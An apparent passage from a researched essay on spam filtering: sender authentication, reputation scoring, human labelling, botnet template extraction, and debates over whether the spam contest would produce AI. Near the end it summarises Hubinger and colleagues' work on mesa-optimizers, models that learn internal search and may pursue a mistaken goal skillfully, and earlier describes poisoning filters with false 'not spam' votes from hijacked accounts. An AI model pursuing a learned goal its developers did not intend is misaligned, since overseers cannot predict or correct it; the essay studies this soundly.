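Fake accounts also threatened the scores. A spammer who controlled thousands of them could send them spam and mark it "Not Spam". Google had to make accounts expensive for anyone who wanted thousands but keep them free for ordinary people, because reputation scores depend on a large number of users.

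Google already made people pass a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for humans and hard for programs, before they could open an account. Taylor and colleagues found that spammers passed the puzzles on to other people. Some were paid to solve them, and others did so to get into an unrelated website, without knowing they were helping spammers. Between 2006 and 2010 the Gmail team put much of its work into a spam filter for sign-ups. Hearn built a system that sent each visitor's browser a randomly generated, encrypted program that could detect automated sign-ups. Users who seemed suspicious had to enter a code sent to their phone.

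Google could measure its success by the prices on a Russian website that sold accounts in bulk. Gmail accounts cost about $25 per thousand when the work began and roughly four times as much by 2014, when Hotmail accounts cost $10 per thousand. Hearn thought the Gmail price could not go much higher, because at that level it became profitable to buy SIM cards in bulk and use up their phone numbers.

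Levine (2025), in *SPF/DKIM/DMARC et.al*, estimates that the spam he gets from throwaway accounts at large providers goes out in batches of about 1,000 messages at most. If each account sends one such batch, a million messages require 1,000 accounts, which cost $100, up from $25 at the earlier price. The Storm botnet got about one buyer for every 12 million messages. At that rate, the accounts alone would cost $1,200 per sale instead of $300. The comparison is rough, since mail from a Gmail account reaches more inboxes than mail from a botnet. It suggests that free accounts had become too expensive for the least selective spam, though perhaps not for scams that earn more per message.

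### What sender authentication proves

Sender Policy Framework (SPF) is the most common check on where a message comes from. A domain's owner publishes a list of the internet addresses that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the connecting machine is on it. The list can end with an instruction to reject mail from any other machine or to treat it with suspicion. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF lists at 56.5% of 12 million domains. SPF often fails when someone forwards a message, because the forwarding server is not on the original sender's list.

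DKIM, or DomainKeys Identified Mail, developed from the DomainKeys system that Gmail used in 2006. The sending server adds a digital signature to each message, and the receiving server verifies it with a key that the domain publishes. A valid signature shows that the domain signed the message and that nobody has since altered the signed parts. The signature usually remains valid when the message is forwarded.

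A message can pass SPF and DKIM and still have a forged From line, because neither has to check the domain shown there. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) closes this gap by requiring the domain in the From line to match one that passed SPF or DKIM. It also lets the domain's owner ask receiving servers to reject mail that fails, put it in the spam folder or take no action.

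Together these checks can show that a message comes from the domain it names, but not that the domain belongs to the company the reader has in mind. A 2005 post headed *Micorsoft's Sender ID Authentication*, on a mailing list for network operators, gave the example of mbna-account.com and mbna-accounts.com. Only one belonged to the bank MBNA, but either could pass. Many mail programs also show only the sender's name and hide the address, so a stranger can appear as "Paypal Customer Service". Still, a contributor to *DKIM and DMARC, Email explained from first principles*, a discussion among email engineers, had heard from large providers that DMARC blocks a great deal of phishing that uses the real company's domain.

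The checks also don't show that anyone wants the message. Spammers were among the first to adopt them, and doing so could improve their reputation scores. *Anti-Spam Firms Tie Sender ID to Reputation*, a 2005 ClickZ post, reports that the security company IronPort raised a sender's reputation by as much as three points for publishing records for Sender ID, a close relative of SPF. The post also reports that another security company, CipherTrust, said more spam than legitimate mail was passing SPF.

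*How is E-mail Sender Authentication Used and Misused?* (Mori, Takahashi and colleagues, 2011) found SPF records at 37% of about 66,000 domains on a Spamhaus list, compared with 58% of the 500 most popular websites. Some spammers had authorised every address on the internet, so any hijacked computer would pass the check. Others had listed the servers of well-known mail services alongside their own, apparently to make their domains look legitimate.

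This did not worry supporters of authentication. eWeek argued that spammers who published these records were "playing right into our hands", because they gave reputation services a reliable name to score. The designers had expected it. Wong included a chapter in *Meng's White Paper on Sender Authentication Deployment* on what spammers would do next, such as buying their own domains, reusing expired ones and trying to fool reputation services. Authentication alone does little against spam, but it makes reputation scores much harder to escape. Spammers who can no longer forge a respected domain have to build up the reputation of one they control, and they lose that reputation once people report their mail.

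### The rules for bulk senders

Authentication was optional for most senders until large providers began to insist on it. In 2022 Google started to require some form of it for all mail to Gmail addresses. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, reported that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users then fell by 75%.

Google and Yahoo introduced stricter rules for bulk senders in February 2024, and Microsoft followed with its own in 2025. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as any domain that sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within a day, even if it does so only once. The domain must use both SPF and DKIM and publish a DMARC record, although the record can specify no action. Marketing messages must let recipients unsubscribe with one click.

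Google also tells bulk senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never to let it reach 0.3%. For a sender that gets 5,000 messages into inboxes each day, that means fewer than five reports a day, and never as many as fifteen. These limits are low, but many people delete messages they dislike without reporting them, so a report rate of 0.3% may mean that a much larger share of recipients did not want the mail. In November 2025 Google began to reject more of the mail that breaks its rules.

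Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports the results Google released for 2024. Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 65%, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. AutoSPF, which like Valimail sells authentication services, says the comparison is with 2023. The figures imply that unauthenticated mail fell from about 408 billion messages to 143 billion.

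The rules changed how people send mail, but these numbers do not measure spam. A legitimate company that fixes its records reduces the count of unauthenticated messages, and so does a spammer who sets up DKIM. Even if the whole drop of about 0.7 billion messages a day had been spam, it would equal only about 5% of the nearly 15 billion unwanted messages Gmail blocked each day in 2023.

### Harm to innocent senders

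A reputation system penalizes a sender for everything that appears to come from the same source. Someone who takes over a blocked internet address inherits its record, and a company that shares a mail server with a spammer can have its mail blocked too. Li and colleagues monitored the outgoing servers of popular websites and found that up to 77% had been on a blocklist at some time. They also showed that an attacker could get innocent servers listed. Fourteen operators listed the team's own harmless test servers, and the listings took seven to 30 days to expire.

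Authentication can make such mistakes worse. Word to the Wise, a site about email delivery, describes a company that typed "/8" instead of "/29" in its SPF record, which authorised 16,777,216 addresses instead of eight. Spammers elsewhere in that range were forging its domain, and their mail now passed as the company's own. The company's reputation fell, and Gmail sent its real messages to the spam folder.

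New senders have no record, and Singaraju and Kang point out that there is no fair score to start them on. If the score is high, spammers can exploit it with one new domain after another, and if it is low, nobody will accept a newcomer's mail. They proposed making senders earn trust over many periods, which would make spamming too slow to be profitable, but a small business with a new domain would have to wait just as long.

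Small mail providers are also at a disadvantage in filtering, because they see too little mail to score most senders themselves. Taylor hoped that an independent service would offer public scores. In a comment on Buchheit's post, Mason wrote that SpamAssassin's developers would love to use Google's data, but that the only public reputation data were the old blocklists. Large providers also have a cost advantage, since a provider with ten times as many users does not need ten times as many engineers. In *A Zero Spam Mail System*, Google engineer Brandon (2019) acknowledged this advantage but liked to think that Gmail's filter had been better even when the service was much smaller than its rivals.

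### Why the scores stay secret

Taylor and colleagues at Google considered sorting each user's spam folder by how suspicious the messages were, which would have helped people find legitimate mail. They decided against it because spammers open accounts to test their messages and could have used the order to see which drafts came closest to passing the filter. Google left the scores out of message headers for the same reason.

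Hearn defended secrecy for spam filters because it worked, although relying on it is usually considered poor practice in computer security, since a secret may leak. A spammer who does not know which features the filter scores cannot be sure of having changed them all. Secrecy also harms honest senders, who often can't find out why their mail has disappeared.

The system also needs access to everyone's legitimate mail, because it could never give a sender a good score from spam alone. Hearn considered what would happen if email were encrypted so that providers could not read it. Users' own devices would have to extract the features and report the results. Spammers could study the program on those devices to learn what it measured, and send in reports about mail that never existed. Hearn concluded that filtering by reputation would then be close to impossible.

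### Borrowed and stolen reputations

The economic argument assumes that spammers bear the loss when a filter destroys a sender's reputation. This was not true of the spammers who hijacked accounts from about 2010, because the reputations they damaged belonged to other people. A hijacked account has a good record, and its owner's contacts expect mail from it. Reputation scores were not enough to stop the hijackers, and Google needed about two and a half years and a separate team working on account protection to get the problem under control.

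Spam from a large provider causes a similar problem for everyone else. Spamhaus complained that spammers were sending more and more mail through servers that Google's ordinary users share, and compared those users to "human shields". Blocklisting the servers would stop the spam but also a large amount of legitimate mail, and only Google could tell the spammers' accounts from the legitimate ones.

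Reputation also depends on past behavior, and a scammer who breaks into one landlord's account and writes to twenty tenants may be finished before anyone reports the message. The account is genuine, all the authentication checks pass, and there may be no link to check, so any warning has to come from the request in the message.

### How much of the work reputation does

The people who ran Gmail's filter gave reputation most of the credit. Brandon wrote in 2019 that Taylor would still recognise the system, although it had become faster and larger, now scored many more features, and had added machine learning for "some edge cases". According to a press release in Dark Reading (2009), most large providers were by then using reputation to identify junk mail.

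Google's other descriptions make reputation one part of a larger system. Taylor and colleagues describe a program that learned how to combine a huge number of features and how much to trust each. Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail’s spam filters*, puts machine learning first, although the signals he lists are internet addresses, domains, authentication and users' reports. According to the software vendor OnVoard, Google has announced that it will retire the pages that show senders their reputation, partly because reputation is only one of many factors in whether mail arrives.

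These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the filter also learns reputation scores. A score records earlier judgements of a sender's mail by users and the rest of the filter. Reputation lets a provider apply one judgement to millions of later messages, and spammers have to pay to escape a bad reputation. But users or the rest of the filter still have to recognise the first spam from each new source.

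## The view that people did the adapting

Users often spot new spam before the filter does. On the view that people did the adapting, the defenders always had general reasoning, because people supplied it from outside the filter. They did so through four kinds of work:

- Users report the spam that reaches their inboxes and rescue good mail from the spam folder.
- Volunteers label samples of mail for the filter to learn from.
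- Analysts study spam campaigns and write rules or blocklist entries against them.
- Engineers invent new features for the filter to measure, and rebuild it when spammers get ahead of it.

### Why Gmail let its users define spam

Hearn liked Gmail's rule that spam is whatever users say it is, because it ended the disputes over blocklists. Bulk mailers could contest an operator's policy, but not their own recipients' opinion. The rule could be programmed exactly, even though it was vague enough to cover anything spammers came up with. When a new kind of scam appeared, nobody at Google had to classify it first, because users would mark it as spam.

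The drawback is that users disagree. Taylor and colleagues found bulk mail hard to classify because some people want a mailing that others regard as spam. In *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail*, Yih, McCann and Kołcz (2007) tested four ways of detecting such messages. The most reliable was to learn from campaigns that different users had labelled differently.

People also report newsletters they signed up for, because that is easier than unsubscribing. Graham-Cumming (2006) points out in *SpamOrHam* that spammers had made this worse by putting unsubscribe links in their own messages. Anyone who clicked one confirmed that the address worked and received more spam.

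### Hotmail's volunteers

Microsoft trained its first released spam filter on the mail of 20 users, who collected and sorted it by hand, and then left the filter unchanged for many months. Spam changed little at the time, so words like "free" and "money" remained good evidence of spam. Once filters became common and spammers adapted their wording, Microsoft needed much more labelled mail, and sooner. By 2007 its Hotmail service was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to mark a message from their own mail as spam or good. If each answer took ten seconds, that would be about 278 hours of human judgement a day, the work of about 35 full-time employees.

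A Microsoft patent, *Feedback loop for spam prevention*, describes how such a scheme differs from a report button. The program picks a sample of each volunteer's incoming mail, including messages the existing filter has marked as spam, and the volunteer labels each one as spam or legitimate. People who use a report button correct only the mistakes they notice, and many Gmail users hardly ever looked in their spam folder. A filter that learned only from reports could therefore go on blocking one kind of legitimate mail for a long time. The volunteers' labels would reveal the error. They are probably also harder to rig, because the program chooses the messages.

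### Wrong labels and false votes

Graham-Cumming built a website where visitors sorted messages from a public test collection, which combined Enron's mail with spam from elsewhere. Within about a month, they cast over 207,000 votes. They agreed with the collection's official labels on about 92% of the messages they voted on. Several visitors marked a genuine US Airways promotion as spam, and many accepted a fake PayPal message as real.

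The mistake about US Airways is understandable, since a stranger could not know whether an Enron employee had asked for airline offers. The mistake about PayPal is more worrying. If people who fall for a phishing message move it out of the spam folder, a filter that learns from them may start delivering similar messages to everyone.

Spammers also vote, using hijacked accounts as well as fake ones. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied attacks in which bots took over large numbers of webmail accounts and marked incoming spam as "not spam". The false votes let the spammers' addresses keep sending for longer. The researchers' method detected 1.1 million possibly hijacked accounts in four months of voting data from a large webmail provider, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. Making new accounts harder to open does not stop this attack, because real people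 opened the hijacked accounts.

Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, writes that the most common kind of poisoning "we observe" is an attempt to shift a classifier's boundary by corrupting its training data. A provider can give more weight to users whose earlier reports proved reliable, but a spammer can make accounts report honestly until the provider trusts them.

### Analysts at work

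Terry Zink became a spam analyst in 2004 at Frontbridge, a filtering company that became part of Microsoft. In *What does a spam fighter do all day?*, a series of posts on Microsoft's site, he explains how he turned customers' complaints into rules. A program sorted the subject lines and link domains in the reported messages by frequency. Zink looked through the list for suspicious domains, found all the messages that contained them and wrote a rule to cover the whole group. If the headers showed that a message had already triggered some rules, he could adjust those instead. But customers rarely included the original headers, and they regularly sent in mail that was not spam.

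Software gradually took over the simpler parts of the job. Until July 2006, the analysts researched every blocklist entry by hand. After that, Zink writes, a program searched the logs for addresses to block, and blocklists eventually stopped 85% of all traffic before content filtering. People still had to judge difficult removal requests, such as one from a company that might be legitimate or might have an infected computer sending spam. Zink moved on to designing new features, including an application to process those requests faster.

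The work also became more specialised. In *A couple of types of spam analysts*, Zink recalls that the original team of five wrote rules and built tools. Later, "grinders" dealt with rules, blocklists and false positives every day, while "coders" developed tools and features. Few people did both.

Spamhaus handles 7.5 million internet addresses and 3 million domains a day, according to *Between input and output* (Arnold, 2024), so programs have to do most of the processing. Arnold, a Spamhaus investigator, says the organization uses machine learning heavily but still needs manual investigation. Investigators try to find the people behind the addresses, and a lead can start with a detail as small as the same city district appearing repeatedly.

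In one case, a network was registered to a front man in Belgium, and a mistake revealed the company behind him. Because Spamhaus knew who controlled them, it could later list, as a precaution, addresses that the company leased elsewhere. A reputation score could not have flagged those addresses in advance, because it is based on mail already sent. Arnold gives no figures, however, for how much of the blocklist depends on such detective work.

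### Templates from captured bots

Botnets produced their spam from templates. A template contains fixed text and gaps that the bot fills with random characters or entries from a list, such as a list of subject lines. A defender who has the template can write a filter that matches every message it can generate.

To get a botnet's spam template, analysts had to work out how that botnet communicated, which took a great deal of effort. Dark Reading's *Spammers Turn the Tables Again* describes how security researcher Joe Stewart took apart SpamThru, a program that received its templates in encrypted form. Soon after he published some of his findings, the botnet's template servers stopped responding.

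Pitsillidis, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Botnet Judo*, found a way to recover templates without studying the communication. They ran captured bots in a closed environment, intercepted the spam and had a program work backwards from the messages:

1. It finds the pieces of text, at least six characters long, that occur in every message in the same order. These are the fixed text.
2. It compares what fills each gap between them and decides whether the bot chose from a list or generated random characters.
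3. It writes a regular expression that matches the fixed text, the phrases on each list and the right kind of random characters.

In the second step, the program has to judge whether it has seen a whole list. It supposes that one phrase is still missing and is at least as common as the rarest phrase seen so far. If that rarest phrase makes up a share f of the m messages, the chance of having missed another one is at most

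(1 − f / (1 + f))^m

Suppose four messages contain three different brand names, and the rarest appears once. Then f is 0.25 and the result is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so there could easily be a fourth brand. The researchers required 99% confidence, which would take 21 messages if f stayed the same.

They tested the filters on spam from other copies of the same bots. With 100 training messages for each new filter, the program missed 0.13% of the spam from two botnets and just over 1% from two others. It blocked no legitimate messages out of more than a million. A commercial filter at the researchers' university caught only 7.5% of the spam from one of these botnets, Gheg, which routed its links through google.com.

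The program automated the rule writing that Zink had done by hand. People still had to capture the bots, get past the bots' checks for laboratory conditions, and keep them running without releasing any spam. Some botnets didn't send templates to a bot until tests showed that it could send real spam.

The researchers also built their own knowledge of email into the program. For example, they programmed it to recognise dates, because otherwise it would have treated the current date as fixed text and produced a filter that soon stopped working. Each filter worked only against the botnet it came from. Spammers could respond by giving every bot a different template, a problem that Pitsillidis and colleagues left for future research.

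The method was fast but may still have been too slow. Bots in two of the botnets each sent between 118 and 194 messages a minute, so a single bot could supply 100 examples in under a minute. The program then needed at most a few more seconds. In Boing Boing's *Fighting spam with captured botnet hosts*, Michael O'Reirdan, who chaired an industry group against email abuse, says even a one-minute delay would be "long enough for a very substantial spam campaign".

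### The day Gmail's spam checks failed

Engineers rebuilt Gmail's filter to keep up with spammers, and they also have to keep it running. On 24 January 2026, Gmail's spam checks failed at high rates for 4 hours and 53 minutes. Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026) traces the failure to a temporary error in a component that analyses incoming messages. Other parts of the system automatically retried failed requests, and the retries overloaded the spam checks for hours. Affected messages carried a banner warning that Gmail had not scanned them for spam, and some arrived up to ten minutes late.

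Automated monitoring alerted engineers ten minutes after the failure began. They added computing capacity, limited the retries, and switched off some functions, including one kind of message analysis. Google then planned emergency controls that would let its staff adjust the traffic by hand.

People had to help the filter recover from a fault that its automatic response had made worse. But Google does not blame spammers, and any large online service can break down this way. The incident is therefore better evidence that a filter needs maintenance than that people do the adapting.

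### Does the learner do the real work?

Supporters of learning filters can accept all this and reply that labels are only training data. People can recognise spam one message at a time, but a learning algorithm uses their labels to build a filter for billions of messages. It can also reduce the work by selecting only the most informative messages for people to label. Kumaran describes Gmail's method as "machine learning powered by user feedback", which is consistent with both views.

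The best evidence for this reply comes from Cormack and Kołcz's *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (2009). They trained 17 filters on the votes from Graham-Cumming's website, using one vote for each message. Two visitors who judged the same message disagreed about 10% of the time, and single votes differed from the official labels 6.9% of the time. Yet the best filter, a support vector machine, had an error rate of only 1.8% against the official labels.

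The filter was more accurate than the people who had trained it, because random mistakes largely cancel out. If a few people mislabel airline offers, most of the labels on such offers are still right, and the filter follows the majority. Sculley and Cormack had earlier found that real users' mistakes harmed filters even more than random ones did, but Cormack and Kołcz argued that errors in the test labels had distorted that result.

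The design of the learner mattered a great deal, though. The researchers had changed a setting in the support vector machine to make it less sensitive to wrong labels. With the original setting, the same machine had an error rate of 6.0%, the worst of the 17.

Averaging also doesn't correct mistakes that most people share. Cormack and Kołcz defined the correct label as the one a majority of voters would choose, so a phishing message that fooled most of them would count as legitimate. Votes that spammers coordinate don't cancel out either.

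A learner is also limited to the features that engineers give it. In the summer of 2006, spammers began to embed pictures of text in their messages, and Zink's team was not ready. More labels would have done little to help a filter that counted words, because the sales pitch was in the picture and any text around it could be harmless. In *July 12 - My third year anniversary!* (2007), Zink recalls working six days a week to deal with a new outbreak every week. The rules he wrote by hand blocked over a billion messages in less than a year, and the problem shrank sharply after the team added new features to the filter.

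## The view that filters would have to become intelligent

Engineers kept filters working by finding new features to measure, such as suspicious words, bad links and embedded pictures. Spammers can remove any of these features once they know about it, but they have to keep the message's purpose, because spam makes money only if it asks the reader to do something. Some writers therefore expected the contest to push filters gradually towards understanding what the sender wants the reader to do.

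In *Spam Filtering's Last Stand*, Bowers had already compared a Bayesian filter to a person who skims a message for keywords without taking in its meaning. He added that combining filters would not help much, because different filters tend to miss the same messages. If three filters that catch 90%, 99% and 50% of spam made independent mistakes, only 0.05% of it (0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5) would get past all three, but the real share would be higher.

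Bowers saw no next step for automatic filters. He wanted to charge senders for email, or to build a "web of trust" that would identify spammers as people whose mail nobody should accept. Other writers agreed that filters would run out of outward signs of spam to detect, but thought the contest with spammers would produce the intelligence that filters lacked.

### The predictions of 2004

In January 2004, The New York Times' *That Gibberish in Your In-Box May Be Good News* (2004) compared spammers to organisms that mutate at random to escape the filters. A blog post the following month, *Spam Will Lead To Artificial Intelligence*, set out where such a process might lead:

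1. Spammers use Markov chains, programs that choose each word according to which words usually follow the one before it. The resulting text fools filters that judge words one at a time.
2. Filters start to analyse grammar, and apply Bayesian statistics to the structure of sentences.
3. Spammers write better sentence generators.
4. Filters get better at judging context, and the two sides eventually "co-evolve machine intelligence".

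Only the first step had happened, and the post was partly a joke. It ended with a robot travelling back in time to kill Thomas Bayes, after whom Bayesian filters are named. The sequence also has a gap at the third step, because a spammer who needs grammatical sentences can copy them from a book. Copying takes no intelligence, and a grammar checker would find no errors in the copied text.

That August, Techdirt's *Small Step For Spam, Giant Leap For AI?* described spam as "a sort of Turing test". In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Techdirt suggested that the contest over spam might advance AI, but joked that because AI is always ten years away, a solution might be too.

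Three days later The Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, summarised a ZDNet article whose argument depended more on funding. The article argued that filters would have to become increasingly intelligent and might one day pass a Turing test themselves. Its author hoped the damage done by spam would lead people to fund basic research into machine knowledge, which seemed unlikely to get funding otherwise.

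### Stross's argument

The science fiction writer Charles Stross made a fuller version of the argument in "It's made out of meat", a diary post of 22 December 2010. The linguist Mark Liberman quoted it at length and answered it the next day in Language Log's *The case of the missing spamularity*. Stross was discussing the singularity, the idea that a machine as intelligent as a person would soon lead to machines far more intelligent than people. He argued that a machine with human-level intelligence was likely to emerge from spam.

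The argument needs four premises:

- Software can in principle handle language as well as people do. Stross assumed this for the sake of argument.
- Spammers gain from messages that pass for personal mail, so they will write software to produce them.
- A filter's job is to tell human writing from the output of a program.
- Each side has a strong incentive to beat the other, so neither can stop improving.

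On these premises, spammers are writing software to pass a Turing test that filter makers are writing software to administer. Stross compared the two sides to predators and prey that evolve together. He called the end point the "Spamularity", a world in which advertising programs that pose as people dominate communication.

The weakest premise is that a filter's job is to tell machine-written email from human-written email. Programs write a great deal of legitimate email, such as receipts and password resets, and people write many scams by hand. A filter that blocked only machine-written messages would block the receipts and deliver those scams. One reader of Language Log also pointed out that filters looked for disguised links, false headers and large numbers of identical messages, which good English would not hide.

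Graham had already seen spam that passed this sort of test. Some messages advertising a dating service posed as email from a woman who wanted to meet the recipient, and he found their text statistically indistinguishable from what a real person might send. Filters could still check the headers and the link, so he did not conclude that they had to understand such messages.

*AI spam*, a web comic from March 2010, drew a bleaker conclusion than Stross: once spammers also had true AI, nobody could tell spam from human writing, and the best possible filter would do nothing. This too confuses human writing with legitimate mail. A scam message about overdue rent, however well written, still has to ask the tenant to pay into a new account, and an intelligent filter could treat that request as suspicious. The comic's conclusion is more plausible for spam that asks for nothing unusual, such as a stock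 tip.

### Liberman's reply

Liberman objected that the spam reaching his email and blog filters was not becoming any harder to tell from legitimate messages. Spammers were not even trying to match SCIgen, a program that was generating fake scientific papers five years earlier. He did not dispute that machines might one day use language as people do.

He gave examples from a recent flood of comments on his blog. One began "my kinfolk is frank" and continued "i virtuous poorness to say that this is an fantabulous journal billet". The program had apparently started from a sentence like "my name is Frank and I just want to say that this is an excellent blog post" and swapped in synonyms without regard to meaning. In another version, "Frank" became "frankfurter". Liberman wrote that he would have given the program a C, "out of pity", if a student had submitted it for an AI class 20 years earlier.

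Liberman suspected that spammers gained much more from spreading messages quickly than from writing them well. Some features of a message did affect how much it earned, but he thought they had little to do with seeming human. A reader suggested that this was partly because many people online have limited English and may find broken English more believable, since it is closer to their own. The cleverest trick Liberman had seen lately was to repost someone's earlier comment with a link added. The text was convincing because a person had written it, and the spammer's program only had to copy it.

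Liberman's evidence was informal, and he jokingly admitted that if some spam already passed for human, he would not have counted it as spam. This is a real problem for anyone who judges spammers' skill by the spam they notice. But a spammer has to get people to click, buy or pay, and a large, successful campaign would leave many victims who knew what had happened.

Another reader offered a different defense of Stross, arguing that the poor quality of spam in 2010 could not refute him because he had asked where AI would emerge if it was possible, and had not said that it was already emerging. That is fair, but Stross had also written that spam was becoming more subtly targeted with each round, and Liberman's examples count against that claim.

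### Whether an arms race makes anyone smarter

Several readers of Language Log questioned the comparison with evolution. One, who signed as William Ockham, noted that hunted animals do not always become cleverer. Fish lay so many eggs that a few of the young survive anyway, and spammers seemed to rely on numbers in the same way. Another reader observed that military arms races often stall after a burst of invention, or end because one side wins easily. Neither outcome fits Stross's assumption that both sides keep improving until they reach human ability.

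A reader called Barry made the more basic objection that people had devised every advance on both sides. Filters learned from examples, but people designed the improvements to how they learned. For intelligence to emerge from the contest itself, a program would have to invent new spamming techniques on its own. Barry thought this so difficult that AI researchers would probably manage it before spammers did.

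This agrees with the evidence from Zink's team and Gmail's engineers, who supplied whatever general reasoning the defence needed. Barry was also broadly right about where the technology would come from. Since 2022, spammers have had fluent machine-written text from language models that AI companies built for other purposes.

Charles Gaulke, another reader, thought spammers and filters faced different problems. Getting past a filter might turn out to be like chess, which people once expected to require intelligence but computers mastered largely by searching through possible moves. A spammer's program might only have to produce gibberish without a pattern. The filter had the harder job because it had to catch both gibberish and clever imitations of real mail, and even people sometimes failed at that. If he was right, filters might need intelligence even though spammers' programs did not.

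### Bounded services or a general agent

AI safety researchers have since debated a broader version of this question that isn't about spam. They disagree about whether many systems with limited jobs can do what people want from advanced AI, or whether some tasks will require a single system with general abilities.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued for limited systems. Earlier work had usually imagined a highly advanced AI as one agent pursuing its own goals. Drexler instead proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep extending its abilities. The report has no section on spam. Its main example of a safe service is translation, where a system could become far better than any human translator while still only translating.

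Drexler also distinguished a system's knowledge from its task. Broad knowledge of the world improves a translation system, but its task stays the same. A spam filter could likewise have the general reasoning that earlier filters lacked, along with knowledge of rents, landlords and bank accounts, and still only sort mail. Even redesigning filters, which people have always done, could become another bounded service. Drexler acknowledged that services could help bad actors too, and a service that writes persuasive letters would be as useful to a spammer as to anyone else.

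Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, doubted that it would last. His *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) does not mention spam either. His central objection is that the more powerful a service is, the harder it is to ensure that it is safe, but weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single general agent.

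Ngo argued that many complex tasks do not divide neatly. To write his essay he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he could not see how one service could form that impression and another do the writing. The false rent notice poses a similar problem for a filter, which can detect the fraud only by considering the request, the sender and the tenant's usual arrangements together. Such a filter would need to understand a good deal about each user's affairs, and its mistakes would be much harder for its operators to predict than those of a program that adds up word scores.

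Ngo also expected developers to merge services that needed the same abilities, because that would be more efficient. Developers have since moved in this direction by training large general models and adapting each one to many tasks. But Ngo agreed with Drexler about the earlier stages. He thought AI might replace lawyers in most cases by imitating court documents, without understanding the law as people do. A spam filter might similarly learn to imitate a careful reader's judgments on most mail, and fail only on messages unlike any it had seen.

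### When training produces a model that searches

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when training would produce a model that works out its own solutions. They discuss image classifiers, which, like spam filters, only assign labels, though they do not discuss spam itself. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on a goal represented inside it. The training process is an optimizer because it searches for settings that reduce errors, but the classifier it produces generally is not, since it just applies those settings. Goodman and Yih's filter is not an optimizer either, because it just adds up the weights of the words in a message.

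Training can also produce a model that does its own searching, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. They used a simple formula to show why varied tasks might favour one:

effort available for each kind of case = (P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the total training effort, and N is the number of different kinds of case, each of which needs its own solution. The model can apply an amount of search x to whatever case it is given, and building in that ability uses f(x) of the training effort. Training has to divide the rest among all N kinds. Effort is measured in bits, each of which halves the number of solutions still under consideration.

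Suppose, with invented numbers, that P is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 50 bits of training. A model that puts everything into search gets 20 bits for each kind of case, however many kinds there are. A model that does no searching has to divide its tuning among the kinds, so it gets 100 bits for each if there are 10 kinds, but only 10 bits for each if there are 100. Search is better when there are more than 50 kinds.

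A filter that faces a few families of pharmacy advertisements has a small N, so stored word scores can be enough. Spammers who invent a new scam for every mailing make N larger. A model that relies on stored solutions also must be retrained before it can handle anything new, while a model that searches can respond to the first message of a new kind. This is the best theoretical support for the view that varied attacks push a filter towards reasoning.

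Hubinger and colleagues suggested that tasks involving people might have a similar effect. People pursue goals, so a model that predicts their behaviour may need some way to reason about goals, and it could then use that reasoning in its own search. Working out who gains from a new account number is an example of reasoning about goals.

Other parts of their argument suggest that filters may not develop internal search. They thought that restricting a system's task, as Drexler proposed, might make such search less likely, although they warned that a service could still develop it. They also expected a penalty on running time to favour stored rules of thumb. A large provider's filter faces such a penalty because it has to judge billions of messages a day with little computation for each. And a program can search without understanding language, as chess programs do, so even if N were large,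 it would not follow that a filter must read as people do.

A model that searches might also pursue the wrong goal. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a program learns to reach the doors in a maze where every door is red. It may have learned to look for red objects, and nobody will notice until a door is blue. SpamBayes users had a simpler version of this problem when their filters learned to treat a 2001 date as a sign of legitimate mail. Those filters only gave some messages bad scores, whereas a model that searches could pursue its mistaken goal skillfully. Hubinger and colleagues called their work speculative, and in 2019 they knew of no system that had become dangerous in this way.

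### What each view predicts

If Stross and the 2004 writers were right, spam should become steadily more like personal mail. Filters that count words or score senders should become less effective until their operators replace them with systems that understand text. Their view would be doubtful if spam stayed crude for many years, or if simple filters kept catching well-written spam.

Liberman's explanation predicts that spam will stay crude for as long as better writing costs spammers more than it earns them. It also allows spam to improve suddenly if good text becomes almost free, so fluent spam would not refute him. How filters perform against fluent spam is more telling evidence. Graham's view implies that they should still catch most of it by its links and headers, and miss mainly messages that have no link and come from accounts with a good record. Bowers expected filters to fail, or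 to block so much legitimate mail that people would stop using them.

Drexler's model suggests that providers will keep a collection of specialised tools, even if some of them come to contain a lot of knowledge about the world. If Ngo is right, scams like the false rent notice will keep getting past the separate tools until providers combine them into a system that can assess all the evidence together.

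## Can spammers beat a learning filter by adding words?

Graham's formula gives a first idea of what added words can do. The message with tokens at .95, .90 and .90 scored about .999. If the spammer adds three words that the filter has never seen, each at .4, the score only falls to .998. Even if unseen words fill the other twelve of the fifteen places that the filter counts, the message scores .92 and is still marked as spam. But adding just three words that the filter strongly associates with legitimate mail, each at .01, brings the original score below .002.

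The attack therefore depends on finding good words, which Graham thought spammers couldn't do and Bowers thought they eventually would.

### Word salad

At first, spammers added words without knowing anything about the filter. They used random or unrelated text, called word salad, or pasted in passages from books and news articles. Graham saw both tricks in 2003 and thought neither worked very well, because most of the random words had never occurred in his mail and the pasted passages looked no more like his mail than like spam. Some spammers also made up names for the From line, such as Krystal and Louella. This made their messages easier to catch, because none of the legitimate strangers who wrote to Graham had those names.

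SpamBayes developers discussed spam with added words in a mailing-list thread that Meyer started in February 2004. Peters examined a recent spam that ended in a long list of odd words. His filter had ignored most of them because it had not seen them before, but "thunderstorm", "bujumbura" and "platypus" had occurred only in earlier spam, so they counted against the message. When spammers draw on the same dictionaries, the rare words they use gradually become signs of spam.

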